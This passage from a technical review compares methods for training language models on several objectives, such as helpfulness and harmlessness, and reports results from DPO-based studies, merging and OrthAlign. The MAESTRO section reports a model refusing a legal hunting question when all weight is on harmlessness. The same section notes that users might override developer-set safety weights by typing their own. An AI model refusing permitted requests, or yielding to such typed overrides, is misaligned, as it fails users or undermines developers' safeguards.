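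The same two responses can therefore get different labels under different weights. If response a scores 3 points higher than response b on helpfulness and 1 point lower on harmlessness, a wins whenever the helpfulness weight is above 0.25. On a fixed pair, this rule would teach the model to switch abruptly from b to a at 0.25, whereas COS-DPO's margin changes gradually with the weight (derived here). MO-ODPO is not limited to this switch because the model keeps writing new responses, and a compromise can win at intermediate weights.

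Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and on Reddit summaries. MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than all baselines except a merge of models trained separately with online DPO, which reached higher scores at the extremes but offered worse trade-offs between them. When a user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and explained the risks, even at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of conditioning suggested making up a CV.

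The model didn't always follow the weights. When training drew mostly extreme weights for the helpful-harmless data, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. For the summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights made the outputs nearly the same whatever weights the user asked for. Gupta and colleagues could avoid both failures by choosing a suitable distribution of training weights, but they conclude that stated weights can guide the result without guaranteeing it.

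Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found the same sensitivity. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training to favour the weights for which the current model gets the lowest weighted reward. This resembles GroupDRO, except that it changes which user requests the model is trained on. MAESTRO uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so the model always learns from new responses.

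Lee and colleagues report hypervolume for three pairs of objectives with LLaMA-2-7B, and MAESTRO had the highest on all three. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for the next-lowest method and 101.94 for training eleven separate models. The comparison included five other methods but not MO-ODPO, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the changing distribution and how much from reinforcement learning.

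The user of a MAESTRO model sets the weights by starting the prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". In one published example, the question is which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. At equal weights, it also advises checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer, even though the activity is legal. Too little weight on harmlessness is more dangerous than too much, and Tsoi and Dönmez warn that a user can set the weights to get less safe answers. Because MAESTRO reads its weights as plain text, a user might be able to override the developer's weights by typing other ones.

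### One objective after the other

In staged training, the developer trains the model on one set of labels and then on the other. The resulting model needs no condition at run time, but it has only one margin for the painkiller pair, so the second stage pushes that margin in the opposite direction from the first.

Suppose helpfulness training has raised u to 2. Developers often use the resulting model as the reference model for the next stage. DPO then treats the pair as if training had not begun, and an equal amount of harmlessness training lowers u by 2, back to 0. If developers keep the original reference model, the harmlessness label starts with a factor of 0.88 rather than 0.5, because the model now gets that label wrong. The same amount of training then lowers u to about −1.6, so the model ends up matching the harmlessness label (derived here, with the vector v held fixed).

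Real datasets contain many different preference pairs, and the effect depends on which objective follows which. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues tested four pairs of objectives in both orders in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (June 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices called an adapter. The table shows what happened to the objective trained first. Its margin is measured against the original model and averaged over held-out preference pairs. Accuracy is the share of those pairs on which the margin has the right sign.

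| Dataset | Order of training | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
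| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness second removed 24% of the harmlessness margin, and training on harmlessness second removed 69% of the helpfulness margin. This is partial forgetting, because the first objective stayed above its starting point. On UltraFeedback, the second stage strengthened the first objective in both orders, which fits that dataset's low conflict rates.

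The average margin can rise even when many pairs get worse. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled but accuracy fell by 9.9 points, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others. With the same training order on HH-RLHF, the pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The average angles between them were 88.4 to 90.4 degrees, and the adapter moved nearly at right angles to its earlier direction. They see little evidence that opposed gradients were the main cause of forgetting, and suggest indirect causes such as drift or a difference in signal strength.

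The two halves of HH-RLHF share less than 1% of their prompts, and Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with reversed labels, so the angles don't measure what happens on a shared pair with opposite labels. The angle for such a pair would always be 180 degrees.

The effects of the first stage are also hard to reconcile with gradients at right angles. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction-following alone raised the honesty margin to 7.471, almost as high as the instruction-following margin of 8.195. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness margin to −0.508. Effects this large suggest that the full gradients of the two objectives partly align or partly oppose each other.

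Small batches could hide alignment between two objectives' gradients. Bhandari and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback in batches of eight, with 7,000 pairs per stage, and measured an average cosine of 0.004 in one order of the stages. If the gradients of any two pairs had a cosine of 0.0005, both within an objective and across objectives, the cosine would be about 0.004 between two batches of eight pairs but about 0.78 between two sets of 7,000 (derived here).

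The study covers one model and one random seed, and it scores existing responses instead of new answers. The loss can be larger in new answers, as it was when Xu and colleagues trained a harmless model on helpfulness pairs.

### Separate models, and merging them

If each objective has its own model or adapter, the objectives don't interfere with each other during training. The helpfulness model is trained to rank the schedule higher, the harmlessness model is trained to rank the warning higher, and the user chooses between them. The objectives interfere again when the developer merges the models to serve both at once.

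The usual way to merge the two models is to take a weighted average of their parameters, as in DPO soups. If the models have margins of 4 and −4 on the painkiller pair, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a merged margin of about 2.4, and equal weights give about 0. These estimates are derived here and assume small parameter changes.

Merging can also damage abilities that the separate models have. Jang and colleagues merged five conditional image models, each trained on a single objective. The separate models had win rates of 47% to 50% on CLIP score, but the merged model's was 32.3%. Merging five standard DPO models worked better, but the merged model's average win rate over the six metrics was slightly below that of one DPO model trained on the human choices.

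Merging models that are already similar is safer. Tsoi and Dönmez, whose predictions from conflict rates came up earlier, also tested whether existing MODPO models can replace a new one when a user wants an intermediate weight. They reused their six models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a target weight of 0.3, for instance, they averaged the adapters at 0.2 and 0.4, then compared the result with a model trained at 0.3. The alternative was to use the nearest existing model:

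| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging came fairly close on both scores, given that helpfulness varied by about 11 points and harm by about 16 across the six models. It was least accurate for helpfulness at a target weight of 0.9. Some of the gap may be noise, because each weight had only one training run. The confidence interval for the difference between the merged model and the model trained directly at the target weight included zero in five of ten comparisons. For the nearest of the six models, it did so in two of ten. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend direct training when the exact trade-off matters.

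Averaging adapters has a further complication. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by a product BA. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, as Tsoi and Dönmez do, gives

¼ · (B1·A1 + B1·A2 + B2·A1 + B2·A2)

instead of the average of B1·A1 and B2·A2 (derived here). The mixed terms do little harm if the adapters are similar, but they could be a source of interference between models with very different objectives.

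At run time, merging requires the user's weights and either a ready-made merge for those weights or enough memory to hold every adapter and combine them on request. Gupta and colleagues consider this resource-intensive if every query can have different weights.

### OrthAlign: separate directions in one model

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains for the objectives in stages and separates the parameter changes made for each. After training for harmlessness, it uses singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into directions, ordered by how much each contributes. It reserves the strongest directions for harmlessness and projects the updates for the next objective into a subspace of the weak ones. PCGrad also uses projection, but it compares two current gradients, whereas OrthAlign protects directions from an earlier stage.

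The rank, or size, of this subspace matters because directions that have little effect at first can become influential once training strengthens them. OrthAlign therefore simulates this strengthening in advance by raising the weakest singular values to the average of the strongest ones. It then chooses the largest rank at which the reward on safety prompts changes by no more than a set tolerance.

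The table shows the harmless rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the helpfulness win rate on ordinary instructions. Lin and colleagues trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, in that order. They took the helpfulness data from the dataset in the table.

| Model and dataset | DPO, harmless | OrthAlign, harmless | DPO, helpful | OrthAlign, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
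| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 52.69% | 87.30% | 70.93% | 71.57% |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 51.92% | 91.34% | 72.91% | 68.83% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.11% | 78.00% | 72.91% | 75.51% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.23% | 88.12% | 73.16% | 67.08% |

OrthAlign preserved far more harmlessness than plain DPO in all four settings. On HelpSteer2 it lost 4 to 6 points of helpfulness, so the objectives were not fully independent. In a separate two-objective test with Llama-3, adding the projection to DPO raised the harmless rate from 71.24% to 93.84% and the helpfulness win rate from 60.24% to 65.71%.

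The harmlessness pairs came from a different dataset than the helpfulness pairs, so an update could help one objective without affecting the other. This isn't possible when the objectives share a conflicting pair. Harmlessness training moves the parameters against v, the direction in which the painkiller pair's margin rises fastest. If OrthAlign protects that whole direction, it removes the entire helpfulness step for this pair. If it protects only part of the direction, the remaining step raises u and makes harmlessness worse (derived here). Updates at right angles still affect the same two probabilities, and without a condition the model can't rank a above b for one objective and b above a for the other.

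The theoretical guarantee doesn't settle this either. Lin and colleagues assume that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions, which is what a developer would need to establish. They also assume that the score curves upwards as the parameters change, but a score that training has brought near its maximum would normally curve downwards.

A user of an OrthAlign model supplies nothing at run time, because the developer has already fixed the order of the objectives and the tolerance. In tests with fixed ranks, larger ranks made the model less safe without making it noticeably more helpful. The harmless rate fell from 93.80% at rank 12 to 81.34% at rank 26, while the helpfulness win rate stayed between 63.59% and 65.79% from rank 14 onwards.
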